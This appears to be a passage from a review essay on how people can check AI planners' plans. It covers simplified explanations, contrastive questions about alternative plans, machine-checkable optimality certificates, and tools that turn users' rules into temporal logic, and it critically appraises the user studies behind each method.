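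The researchers tested abstraction with 28 students, who played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The players had to turn on a switch before they could push a box, but nobody told them this. When they tried an impossible move, half saw an explanation in terms of the full model and half saw an abstract one.

The group with abstract explanations finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other group. They also reported a lower workload (8.4 against 10.1), with the largest difference in mental demand. Sreedharan and colleagues call the difference significant but report no statistical test, and with 14 people in each group it may not be reliable. The students were also learning the rules of a game that rejected their mistakes, so they never had to judge a plan themselves.

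Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023), in *PLEASE*, write explanations as sets of logical statements and use an operation called forgetting to remove terms the user doesn't know. To forget a term, the system keeps every statement that doesn't contain it and combines the statements that do. For the chef, for example, forgetting "batter" could turn "without a whisk there is no batter" and "without batter there is no cake" into "without a whisk there is no cake".

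State abstraction makes the task easier, whereas forgetting a word such as "batter" preserves every conclusion that followed from the original statements and doesn't mention that word. The system never forgets a word that the user knows or that appears in the conclusion, and it stops once the explanation is within a size limit. Vasileiou and Yeoh warn that forgetting every unfamiliar term could leave an explanation that only repeats the conclusion. In their largest test problem, a limit of 80% of the original size reduced an explanation from 85 statements to 68, which is still a lot to check.

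A shorter argument also gives the user fewer places to spot a mistake. Someone who has made batter with a fork might object to "without a whisk there is no batter". She is less likely to see what is wrong with "without a whisk there is no cake", which leaves out the step about batter.

Vasileiou and Yeoh tested their explanations on 120 people recruited online. Each participant read an explanation of why a robot on a small grid had sent some data as well as moving where the participant wanted. The researchers replaced some terms with random Greek letters and told people what one, two or three of the letters meant, depending on their group. Half of each group received an explanation that used only the terms they knew, and half received the standard one.

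Among people who knew two letters, those who got personalized explanations rated how much the explanation helped them understand at 4.45 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.60 for the others. Personalized explanations scored significantly higher on all seven questions among people who knew one or two letters, but on only three of the seven among people who knew three letters.

All seven questions asked people for ratings, including how confident they were that they understood the explanation. None tested whether they did understand it, so a test of accuracy would be worth adding. People found the standard explanations less helpful, which isn't surprising because those explanations contained letters with no stated meaning.

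### Systems without a readable model

All these methods start from a written planning model. For learned systems that have none, *Bridging the Gap* builds part of one from the user's concepts. In its example, from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to reach a key. The system plans to jump over a skull on the way, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left.

The user first supplies concepts such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and the system learns to recognize each one from examples. It then looks for a missing precondition:

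1. List the concepts that are absent in the state where walking left fails.
2. Sample other states close to the ones in the two plans.
3. Whenever walking left works in a sampled state, cross off every listed concept that is absent there.
4. Explain the failure with one of the concepts that remain.

In the example, the system explains that walking left is possible only when there is no skull on the left. If no concept remains, it reports that the user's vocabulary can't explain the failure. The system uses similar sampling to explain costs. If the user suggests attacking the skull, it answers that an attack costs at least 500 when the skull is there, while the whole original plan costs 20.

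Because the method relies on samples, it can fail to rule out a wrong explanation. Suppose there was no rope near the player when walking left failed, and there happened to be one in every sampled state where it worked. The system might then explain that walking left requires a rope nearby. The failure the user asked about would give her no reason to doubt this, but she could test it by asking the system to walk left somewhere without a rope. *Bridging the Gap* reduces the risk by estimating the system's confidence in each explanation and withholding those below a threshold. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) adds that in more complex environments, high-level concepts may not capture when actions work or what they cost.

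Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a more general objection to explaining a complex system with a simple one. Rao treats an AI system as a function that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as another function that approximates it. The complexity of each is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The paper's complexity gap theorem states that any explanation significantly simpler than the system must differ from it on some inputs. This is because an explanation that matched the system on every input would be the same function, with the same shortest program, and so could not be simpler.

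Soundness doesn't conflict with this theorem, because a simplified model only has to be right about the claim in question. The chef's model is wrong about arm movements and how often mixing fails, but right that the robot can't bake a cake without a whisk. Rao also finds that explanations of part of a system's behaviour can be much simpler than explanations of all of it and still be accurate for that part. *Bridging the Gap* uses this by sampling only states close to the plans it compares.

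The theorem also concerns the length of a program's shortest description, which is different from the work of checking its plans. A program that tries every route through the building with 12 junctions can be very short, so it isn't complex in Rao's sense, but the commander still can't compare 4,096 routes by hand. For planners with written models, the main obstacle is usually the amount of reasoning needed to check a plan. The theorem matters more for large neural networks, which may have no short description. A simple account of such a network will be wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which ones.

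### Who checks the simplification?

Mathematicians can check the soundness proofs in the 2025 framework just once, because they apply to every model of the right form. But somebody still has to confirm that the system applied the simplifications correctly each time. This is fairly easy for state abstraction, because each action in the simplified model should be the original action with certain facts deleted. A person or program with both models could compare them line by line without solving any planning problem, and the work would grow only with the length of the model.

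The user sees only the simplified model, so she can't tell from the explanation whether the system invented the whisk requirement. In a kitchen, she can at least look for a whisk and use what she knows about cooking to judge whether the robot needs one. The commander outside the damaged building can't check the robot's explanation this way.

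## Is it easier to check a plan against one's own alternative?

Even with a simplified model, the user is judging a claim about every possible plan. Often she only wants to know why the robot didn't do what she would have done, and comparing two routes is far easier than comparing 4,096. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) presents a method built around such questions. The user asks "why A rather than B?", the planner makes a new plan that includes B, and the user compares it with the original. Unlike model reconciliation, the method doesn't require the system to know what the user believes. The user and the planner only need a shared vocabulary for the task.

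The comparison is easier than an optimality check, but it also establishes less.

### Turning a question into a constraint

In the paper's example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move one pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and can't do this while holding a pallet. They can't be at the same shelf at once. In the planner's plan, which takes 20.003 minutes, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry carries both pallets.

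Tom visits shelf 6 early on, so a user might ask why he doesn't load the pallet that is waiting there. The system handles the question like this:

1. It turns the question into a constraint, "Tom loads the second pallet at shelf 6".
2. It adds a fact to the model that only this action makes true, and adds the same fact to the goal. Every valid plan now has to include the action.
3. The planner solves the new problem.
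4. The system confirms that the resulting plan is valid in the original model.
5. The user sees the two plans side by side, with their costs and with the differences highlighted.

The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer. The user has to work out the reason herself. Tom sets up shelf 6, then shelf 1, and then goes back to shelf 6 for the pallet. Meanwhile, Jerry waits 11 minutes at the next shelf with the other pallet because Tom is in the way.

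She also has to check that the new plan reflects what she meant. Suppose she asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. The planner adds that step and Tom then carries on as before, so the plan takes 23.004 minutes and nobody uses the shelf. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter version in which the suggested action has to contribute to a goal. That plan takes 29.003 minutes, and Tom puts a pallet on shelf 4 only to pick it up again. Both plans satisfy the constraint, but neither would help a user who had a sensible use for shelf 4 in mind.

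### What people ask, and how they rate the answers

To find out what people want to know about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans and collected 168 questions, 157 of which were why-questions. For two of the animations, participants could only ask about decisions or actions in the plan, which probably favoured why-questions. But participants also asked mostly why-questions about the first animation, where they could ask anything.

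| What the question was about | Number |
|---|---|
| Why an action is in the plan rather than left out | 75 |
| Why the plan uses one action rather than another that the person named | 35 |
| Why an action is missing from the plan | 17 |
| The order or timing of actions | 24 |
| Other matters | 17 |

In the most common type of question, the person doubts a step without suggesting a replacement. Model restriction still works for these questions because the planner looks for a plan without that step. The user doesn't need a complete alternative in mind, which makes the method more useful than a tool that only compares finished plans. But common questions aren't necessarily important, and respondents to Wachowiak and colleagues' survey rated why-questions low in importance.

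The second study tested the system itself. Twenty volunteers explored the warehouse plan until they were satisfied that they understood it or no longer found the system useful. Ten saw each new plan with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the two plans side by side without highlighting.

| | With highlighting | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions asked | 5.1 | 3.7 |
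| Average time | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |
| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |

The researchers report a highly significant difference in satisfaction (p ≈ 0.0000001), but that value is too small for a comparison of 20 people's scores. The test seems to have treated each person's several ratings as if they came from different people. The direction of the result is plausible, but its strength is uncertain.

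Because both groups received alternative plans, the study measured the value of highlighting but couldn't show whether having an alternative to compare helps. The researchers also didn't test whether participants understood the plan. Participants' comments suggest that some wanted more than a comparison. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", which is close to asking for proof that the plan is optimal.

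### Tracing a cost difference to its cause

A later method is meant to find why one plan is worse than another. Krarup, Coles and colleagues illustrate it with a delivery example in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, published at the planning conference ICAPS in 2026. A user asks why the planner chose truck 1 rather than truck 2, and the planner finds that a plan with truck 2 takes longer. The answer "truck 2 has to take a longer route" describes the difference but doesn't explain it.

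To find a cause, the system removes the same detail from both problems, solves them again, and checks whether the costs are now equal. For example, if removing a bridge's weight limit makes the costs equal, the limit is a cause. The simplified models in the previous section also leave out details, but they are used to prove a claim about all plans rather than to find why two plans differ in cost.

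Two measures show how well a removed detail accounts for the difference. Let C₁ be the cost of the original plan and C₂ the cost of the user's alternative. Let C₁′ and C₂′ be the costs of the two plans that the planner finds after removing the detail. The degree of convergence is the share of the difference that disappears:

Conv = 1 − |C₁′ − C₂′| / |C₁ − C₂|.

The degree of perturbation is how much the removal changes the cost of the original plan:

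Pert = |C₁ − C₁′| / C₁.

Suppose truck 1 takes 10 minutes to load and unload and 30 minutes to drive over the bridge, for a total of 40. Truck 2 is too heavy for the bridge, so it takes 10 minutes to load and unload and 50 minutes to drive the long road, for a total of 60.

| Detail removed | Truck 1 | Truck 2 | Conv | Pert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | | |
| Weight limit on the bridge | 40 | 40 | 1 − 0/20 = 1 | 0/40 = 0 |
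| Speed limit on the long road | 40 | 55 | 1 − 15/20 = 0.25 | 0/40 = 0 |
| All driving times | 10 | 10 | 1 − 0/20 = 1 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Loading and unloading times | 30 | 50 | 1 − 20/20 = 0 | 10/40 = 0.25 |

The weight limit is the best explanation, since removing it eliminates the difference in cost and leaves the original plan's cost unchanged. The speed limit explains a quarter of the difference. Removing all driving times also makes the costs equal, but it turns the task into a different one. Loading takes equally long for both trucks, so it explains none of the difference.

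If the user's alternative is impossible, the method gives it a very high cost, and the same measures apply. These measures rely on the planner finding good plans for all the problems it solves. If it misses the best plan for one of them, an irrelevant detail could look like a cause, or a real cause could be hidden.

The user can test this kind of explanation by asking the planner to remove the weight limit and looking at the two new plans. To confirm that both now take 40 minutes, she only has to check that each plan is valid and add up its times, but she would still be trusting the planner that neither truck has a faster plan.

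### How people explain cost differences

The ICAPS study tested whether people explain cost differences in this way. Krarup and colleagues recruited 20 people online and gave each four tasks, which involved delivering food, taking images with a satellite, building houses and exploring with a rover. For each task, participants saw the optimal plan and then wrote answers to two questions about why a constraint made the plan worse or the task impossible. This produced 160 explanations.

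People gave a cause in 123 of the 160 cases and only described how the plans differed in the other 37. Two coders identified the 265 reasons that people cited. To test these reasons, the researchers removed the corresponding details from the planning models.

| Effect of removing the detail | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Accounts for the whole difference, original plan's cost unchanged | 127 |
| Accounts for the whole difference, but changes the original plan's cost | 32 |
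| Accounts for part of the difference | 58 |
| Accounts for none of it | 48 |

Of the 265 reasons, 159 (60%) fully accounted for the difference, 58 (22%) partly accounted for it, and 48 (18%) did not account for it at all. The researchers report that 60% is significantly more than 50%, but there is no particular reason to expect people who are guessing to be right half the time. The 18% is more informative, because participants had a full description of the task and had seen the optimal plan.

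More than half of the irrelevant reasons (27 of 48) came from one question about the satellite. The satellite has two instruments, only one of which can be on at a time, and both need calibrating before use. It has to take four infrared images and one visible image. Instrument 2 can take them all, but instrument 1 can't take visible images. Participants had to explain why the job takes longer if instrument 1 takes one of the infrared images.

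Many gave the plausible answer that the satellite now needs a second instrument, which takes time to turn on, calibrate and turn off. But the satellite can do these things while it does something else, so making them instantaneous doesn't reduce the difference, even though every step is in the plan. For example, if a satellite takes ten minutes to turn towards a planet and an instrument takes four minutes to warm up on the way, a faster warm-up saves no time.

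These three durations made up 21 of the 42 reasons people cited for this question. Reasons that did account for the difference included the time the satellite takes to turn and the fact that instrument 1 can't take visible images. The requirement to calibrate both instruments also accounted for it, presumably because it makes the satellite turn towards a calibration target, but the time spent calibrating did not.

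People who offer such a reason themselves would probably accept it from a system too, since it mentions real steps and fits the extra time. Removing the detail and planning again exposes the mistake, but a reader who only checks whether the reason makes sense would miss it. The study didn't test this directly, because participants wrote explanations but never judged anyone else's.

Krarup and colleagues recommend that systems give explanations that account for the whole difference between the two plans, leave the original plan's cost unchanged and contain as little as possible. The data support the last recommendation less well. The researchers had expected people to give a single reason, but only 71 of the 151 explanations with an identifiable reason gave just one. The other recommendations are worth following even where people don't follow them, since a system that imitated human explanations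 would also repeat the mistakes about the satellite.

### When the user's suggestion can't work

When no valid plan can include what the user wants, the 2021 warehouse system reports only that it found no plan. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that explains why the user's suggestion fails and then looks for a plan that keeps as much of it as possible.

In the example, a fire chief is planning how to put out a small fire in Tempe, Arizona. The chief suggests four actions: deploy small engines, deploy big engines, post on social media and address the media. The suggestion is a partial plan, meaning a set of actions with an order, to which the planner may add others. The chief doesn't know that deploying small engines rules out deploying big ones, or that posting on social media rules out addressing the media separately.

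The explanation is a form of model reconciliation. Given the chief's model M_H, RADAR-X looks for the smallest set of corrections E such that no valid plan in M_H + E contains the suggested actions in the suggested order. Unlike the warehouse system, it therefore needs the chief's model in advance. Valmeekam and colleagues chose to refute only impossible suggestions, because the chief may have good reasons to prefer a more expensive plan.

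The smallest refutation can leave out things the chief needs to know. Either of the two conflicts alone makes the full suggestion impossible, so an explanation that mentions only the engines would meet the definition. The chief might then drop the big engines, try again, and discover the problem with the media.

RADAR-X has three ways of revising the plan, which partly make up for this:

- It can find the plan that uses as much of the suggestion as possible.
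- It can show the sets of actions that conflict and let the chief resolve each one.
- It can show the largest sets of suggested actions that do work together and let the chief choose. If the chief can drop either action from each conflicting pair, there are four such sets.

The second option gives the fire chief the most to check. A claim that two types of engine can't be deployed together is short, and the chief may know from experience whether it is true. The commander outside the damaged building can't make that kind of accuracy check.

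### Showing which goals conflict

People also ask why a plan leaves out something they wanted. Krarup and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Rebecca Eifler and colleagues for answering such questions. It finds properties that any plan must have if it does what the user suggests, instead of producing a single alternative plan.

Suppose a robot can photograph three rooms and has to return to its charger after each one. Room A uses 5 units of battery, room B uses 8 and room C uses 4. The robot has 12 units in total, and its plan covers rooms B and C. If the user asks why it doesn't photograph room A, model restriction might show her a plan for rooms A and C, and she would have to notice that room B is missing. A goal-conflict explanation would be that every plan with room A leaves out room B, because the two together need 13 units.

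This is a claim about all plans, but here the user can check it by doing one addition. It would be harder to check if the robot could go straight from one room to the next, because the battery needed would then depend on the order of the rooms. Krarup and colleagues mention a 2022 method, also by Eifler but with different colleagues, that explains such conflicts by relaxing constraints. In this example, one more unit of battery would let the robot do both rooms A and B.

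*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which Eifler co-wrote, presents a conversational interface for these explanations. Several language model agents handle the user's questions and adapt the answers to the user and the context. The interface can work with different explanation methods, and the version in the user study uses goal conflicts. The study compared it with an interface that builds explanations from fixed templates.

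Free conversation lets people ask questions that a menu doesn't offer, but they must also check that the system understood them. If an agent takes "can we skip the far room?" to mean room C when the user meant room B, the user may get a correct answer to the wrong question. RADAR-X addresses a similar problem with spoken suggestions by showing users the words it recognized and asking them to confirm before it goes on. A conversational interface could do the same by showing the exact constraint it sent to the planner.

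### Thinking of the right alternative

A comparison can prove that a plan isn't optimal if the user's question leads to a valid plan that is better on the same measure. Krarup and colleagues tested 840 problems with randomly generated constraints, and on the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the original. In the most extreme case, the length of a plan for stacking crates fell from about 256 to 171. A constraint only removes options, so the planner must have missed these better plans the first time.

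If the user's suggestion loses the comparison, that result proves much less. The planner may have missed the best version of the suggestion, or found no plan within the time limit, as happened with 86 of the 840 problems. Even if it found the best version, other alternatives might still be better than the original plan.

Suppose the robot in the building with 12 junctions proposes the 60-unit route of shorter corridors and misses the 57-unit route, which picks up the key at junction 3 and uses it at junction 9. If the commander asks about junction 5, the planner may miss the key again. If she asks why the robot doesn't take the longer corridor at junction 3, the planner has to go past the key and is more likely to find the better route. But if she writes out the whole route herself and changes only junction 3, her route takes 62 units and the robot's looks better. She therefore has to think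 of the right junction to ask about, and does best if she leaves the rest of the route to the planner.

Krarup and colleagues see questioning as a process in which each answer can prompt the next question. They point out that some sequence of constraints leads to any valid plan. In this building, asking "why not the other corridor?" at each of the 12 junctions would cover all 4,095 alternatives, because every other route differs from the robot's at one junction or more. If the fastest route that takes the other corridor is at least as long as the robot's in each case, the robot's route is optimal.

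This reduces the number of comparisons from 4,095 to 12. But the argument works only if each answer is the best of the 2,048 routes it stands for, and the commander can't check that any more easily than the original claim. People also tend to stop early. The warehouse volunteers with highlighting asked roughly five questions each. If the commander asked about five junctions at random, and the planner found the key only when she asked about junction 3 or 9, she would miss the better route about one time in three.

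A real commander wouldn't choose at random, and she may not need the best route. She might want to avoid the stairs or pass a room where someone could be trapped, and the planner's model includes neither preference. By asking for such routes, she can see how much worse each preference makes the plan by the planner's measure and decide whether it is worth it. Krarup and colleagues expect people to use the method this way, and to finish either with a plan they have shaped themselves or with a better understanding of why they should accept the first one. They add that the system can't detect which of these happened, or whether the user simply decided that her own plan was better.

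Questions can also reveal errors in the model. Krarup and colleagues report that in an earlier project on automated drilling, users first asked general questions to check that the model was correct, then asked about particular decisions once they trusted it. A question about a particular decision can also reveal an error. If the commander asks for route A and the planner finds no way to use it, she may remember that a crew cleared the rubble an hour ago and realize that the model is out of date.

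## Can software do the checking for people?

When the commander asks about a foil, each answer depends on the planner having found the best plan that fits her question. She can't confirm that it has, but a second program might be able to. Checking whether a plan is valid or optimal in a written model requires only calculation, so she could leave both checks to software she has better reason to trust than the planner. She would still have to decide whether the model describes the world and whether the goal is what she wants.

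### Replaying a plan

Software has checked plan validity for decades. VAL, a plan validator that Howey and Long described in 2003, replays a plan in the model and reports whether it is valid and what it costs. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* that the plan is sufficient evidence for this check, so the planner doesn't have to supply anything else.

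A validator could contain a bug, but it is much simpler than a planner because it doesn't have to search. Researchers have also proved some validators correct. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) cites such proofs for classical planning and for temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap.

### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

Replaying a plan can't show that it is optimal. To show that, the planner has to supply a certificate, a proof that another program can check. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced certificates for unsolvable tasks in 2017. In 2023, Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson proposed two kinds of optimality certificate. One requires rewriting the task in a form that can be exponentially larger, and the other suits only some planning methods. Dold and colleagues designed their certificate to be more general.

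Their certificate is built around an invariant, a condition that stays true whatever the robot does. It concerns both the current state and the cost c of getting there. For the door puzzle, where the best plan costs 4, this invariant would do:

- If the robot is holding the key, c is at least 2.
- If the door is unlocked, c is at least 3.
- If the robot is in the room, c is at least 4.

The checker has to confirm three things:

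1. The invariant holds at the start. It does, because c is 0 and none of the three facts is true yet.
2. If the invariant holds before an action, it also holds afterwards.
3. In every state that satisfies both the goal and the invariant, c is at least 4.

The third is immediate, since the goal is to be in the room. The second takes one line per action.

| Action | Least possible cost before | Cost of the action | Least possible cost after | Invariant requires |
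|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch key | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| unlock door | 2 (needs the key) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| enter room | 3 (needs the door unlocked) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| go round | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Costs never go down, so an action can't break the invariant for facts that were already true. The robot therefore can't reach the room for less than 4, and the checker has established this without examining any alternative plans. A false certificate would fail the check. For example, a certificate that set the minimum cost of being in the room at 5 would fail at "enter room", which the robot can complete at a cost of 4.

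Checking a certificate is easier than finding one because the planner may have to search for a long time to find the right numbers, while the checker only has to confirm that they are consistent. In the building with 12 junctions, a certificate could give two minimum costs for reaching each junction, one for a robot that has picked up the key and one for a robot that hasn't. The checker would test each of the 24 corridors at most twice, doing up to 48 small sums instead of checking 4,096 routes.

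Dold and colleagues write the invariant and its three proofs as inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. Let h be 1 if the robot is holding the key, and k be 1 if c is at least 2. The first line of the invariant then becomes

(1 − h) + k ≥ 1,

which fails only if the robot has the key and has spent less than 2. Each step of a proof derives a new inequality from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as adding two of them together. An existing proof checker, VeriPB, can test these steps. The verifier works from the original task and takes the plan's cost from a validator such as VAL, so a planner that had misread the task couldn't pass off a proof about a different one.

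Unsolvability certificates can use the same idea without the costs. For the robot chef, the invariant could be that there is no whisk, batter or cake, and the robot isn't in a cake factory. This is true at the start, no action changes it, and it rules out the goal.

But certificates have limits. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* notes that, for most kinds of planning, proofs of optimality or unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case. If the building had a dozen keys instead of one, the certificate might need a separate minimum for each of the 4,096 combinations of keys. Dold and colleagues prove that writing certificates slows the standard search algorithm, A*, by at most a constant factor when it uses either of two common methods of estimating the remaining cost. But they report no running times, and they have not yet shown that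 their certificates cover cost partitioning, which they call perhaps the most important technique in optimal planning.

Checking can also fail at the translation step. The temporal method converts the planning task into a network of timed automata, which a fast but unverified program analyses. A verified checker then tests the result. A correct proof about the network would be worthless if the conversion had changed the task, so the researchers verified the converter as well. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a similar precaution for answer-set solvers, a related kind of reasoning software. Its checker derives the logical form from the original program instead of relying on the solver's version.

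A certificate would also fill a gap in model reconciliation. Once the commander learned that route A is blocked, a small checker could confirm that the robot's route is optimal on her corrected map. Her confidence would no longer depend on the planner or on how it found the route. But the checker could not verify that route A is really blocked.

### When the rules come from the user

If a language model plans a family holiday, software can't check the plan until somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what the plan must or must not do. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps people without technical training write one. The tool uses a model checker, a program that tests whether every state a system can reach obeys a set of logical rules.

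The rules are in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment", F means "at some moment from now on", and U means "until". VeriPlan works like this:

1. The language model GPT-4 drafts a plan from the user's request and extracts rules from the same request.
2. It translates each rule into temporal logic with the help of templates, then back into English. The user confirms the rule or asks for another attempt.
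3. The user sets a slider for how strict each rule should be.
4. GPT-4 translates the plan into a form that the model checker can read, and the checker tests it against the rules.
5. The user and the language model receive a list of the broken rules, and the language model tries again, up to three attempts in all.

In one test scenario, a counsellor has to escort three relatives to another room, one at a time. One of them can't be left alone with either of the others. The counsellor can solve this by taking that person first, then bringing them back while fetching the others. One participant said they had never considered bringing anyone back until they saw it in a plan.

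The sliders make the result harder to interpret. VeriPlan tests a sample of the rules, and a rule with a lower setting is less likely to be included. One participant chose 70% for the rule that nobody may travel without the counsellor. If a plan then passed, the participant couldn't be sure that the checker had tested it against that rule. Four of the 12 participants said they didn't understand what the percentages did.

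*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the sliders with two categories. Hard rules must never be broken, and the model checker tests whether the plan follows them. Soft rules are preferences, such as a relaxed pace, and a second language model rates how well the plan meets them from one to five stars, with an explanation. Users can write rules in their own words instead of fitting them into templates.

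The researchers tested each system with 12 people, who used the full version, two versions with parts missing, and a language model alone. The table gives the p-values for differences in ratings, all in favour of the full version. A dash means the researchers reported no significant difference.

| Full version compared with | Quality of the output | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPlan: language model alone | 0.0013 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
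| VeriPlan: no rule translator | 0.0011 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| VeriPlan: no sliders | – | 0.047 | – |
| U-Define: language model alone | 0.0037 | 0.0003 | 0.0052 |
| U-Define: hard rules only | – | 0.0074 | 0.041 |
| U-Define: soft rules only | – | – | – |

People clearly preferred both systems to a language model alone. But formal checking may not be what they valued, because removing the model checker from U-Define made no significant difference to any rating (last row). People with the full version did need fewer rounds of fixing their rules (p = 0.018), and participants said that they had to look for violations themselves when they had only soft rules. With samples this small, the studies could also have missed real differences.

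Neither study measured whether the final plans were correct or whether people noticed faulty ones. There is some indirect evidence that people noticed errors, but nobody counted the errors they missed. When VeriPlan ran without its rule translator, five people gave up after at most two attempts because they saw that the system had got their rules wrong. In the first U-Define study, six people were frustrated because the system had misread a hard rule or missed a violation.

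### Naming the broken rule

Participants in both U-Define studies found a list of broken hard rules more useful than the star ratings. In the second study, six professionals, including a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience, planned tasks from their own work. They used the list to check quickly whether a plan could succeed, and two of them wanted to see it before the plan itself. One described the explanations of the soft ratings as "uninvited opinions". In the first study, a participant wondered how a plan could get five stars despite breaking hard rules.

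Fok and Weld's argument would predict this preference, because a named rule gives people something to check and a star rating doesn't. If the system reports that a plan breaks the rule "paint the walls before installing the toilet", the user can find the two steps and see which comes first.

However, this evidence comes from interviews, and the two formats were not compared under the same conditions. The list was always paired with hard rules and a model checker, and the stars with soft rules and a language model. People may have liked the list partly because hard rules matter more to them. A fairer test would show the same violations in both formats.

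A list of broken rules also helps the user catch only one kind of mistake by the checker. If the checker reports a violation that isn't there, she can look at the plan and see that the report is wrong, but a violation it misses won't be on the list, so she has no particular reason to look for it.

Misses can start with the translation. Lee and colleagues compared U-Define's translations of 36 rules with their own and report an average score of 83.12%. The score measures how similar the text is, so it can't be read as the share of rules that U-Define translated correctly. Many of the errors were only differences in wording, but four translations left out a logical connection. One rule required someone to give the cook a snack during the cooking:

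F(cooking ∧ snack).

The system produced F(snack), which a snack at midnight would satisfy. The formula keeps most of the text, but a plan can break the user's rule and still pass the check.

U-Define also translates the plan. Its translations of three plans had 97.4% text similarity to the researchers' own, but it recorded a step for dicing tomatoes as mixing instead of chopping. A rule that chopping must come before cooking might then fail even though the original plan follows it. Users see each rule again in English before they confirm it, but the paper describes no such review for the translated plan.

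The professionals also struggled to list their rules, many of which they followed on "autopilot". The form of temporal logic that U-Define uses could not express some rules, such as keeping to a $3,500 budget or allowing a month for permits. In one case, the system treated "one year" as 12 months when the user meant a nine-month academic year.

### Can people tell what a specification guarantees?

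Researchers often claim that rules in formal logic are easy for people to interpret. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. None of those papers had tested the claim on anyone except their own authors.

They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who didn't move. They also saw a specification for the blue team's plans, written in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators above. They had to choose one of three answers:

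- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plans meet the specification but lose.

The made-up specification F(flag) ∧ F(home) shows why this is hard. It requires the robot to be at the flag at some moment and at home at some moment. A robot that fetches the flag and returns home satisfies it. But a robot that starts at home has met the second half before it moves, so it could go to the flag, stay there, and lose while still satisfying the specification. Anyone who pictures only the robot returning with the flag will wrongly conclude that the specification guarantees a win.

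Each person judged 30 cases. The specifications appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Everyone had practice questions with feedback beforehand, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that they did, without reading them, would have scored about 50%.

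People did tend to answer that the specification guaranteed a win. They were right more often than wrong when it did, but the reverse was true when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan. But the question, as with optimality, is about every possible plan.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the English text, so the symbols can't have been the main obstacle. People more familiar with formal methods scored modestly higher (a correlation of 0.28). Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those who knew formal methods were very confident either way, so an expert's assurance that a specification is safe may be weak evidence unless the expert has tested the specification.

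Earlier studies are consistent with this. Siu and colleagues describe research by Vinter in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z often fell back on everyday reasoning. A short course helped them read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman and colleagues, 2022) examined the mistakes students and researchers make with linear temporal logic. According to Siu and colleagues, participants made many mistakes translating English into formulas but did well translating formulas into English. They also did fairly well at judging whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula, which is much easier than working out what all the permitted sequences have in common.

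More practice doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, in which people work through a task themselves instead of only reading about it, and concluded that system validation was still tricky.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of what a specification allows, or having them choose between several specifications. An example of the robot waiting at the flag would expose the faulty specification at once. But users can also misjudge examples. *CEDAR* (2026) describes a system that learns rules for the video game Minecraft, such as "mining only at night", from counterexamples supplied by a person, and warns that one mistaken counterexample can make the system learn the wrong rule. One of the researchers supplied all the counterexamples in the tests,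 so the tests don't show how often ordinary users would make such mistakes.

### Does delegation remove the problem or move it?

Having software do the checking nearly solves the problem for validity and optimality in a given model. Both are defined the same way for every task, so experts can examine a checker once and everyone else can rely on it. The commander can have good reason to believe that no route is better than the robot's without learning how a certificate works.

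But a checker can only test what somebody has written down. The optimal plan for the door puzzle leaves the door unlocked, because the goal is only to be in the room. If the owner wanted the door locked again, no validator or certificate would reveal the omission. Better planners can make such omissions more serious, since a planner that searches for the optimal plan will skip any step the specification doesn't require.

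A specification can also be ambiguous in ways that are easy to miss. One of VeriPlan's templates expresses the rule that nobody may brown the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed. With shorter names, the formula is

G(¬brown U mix).

The formula works if "mix" stays true after the mixing is done. If "mix" is true only during the mixing, the formula allows people to brown the meatballs only while they are still mixing them. The English sentence would look right to a user in both cases.

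So people still have to check the specification, but this is usually easier than checking the plan. Ten rules are easier to read than a plan of 1,000 steps, and people can reuse them. Five of the six professionals who tried U-Define asked for templates for common rules. A mistake in a reused rule would affect every plan checked against it, but more people would have a chance to find it.

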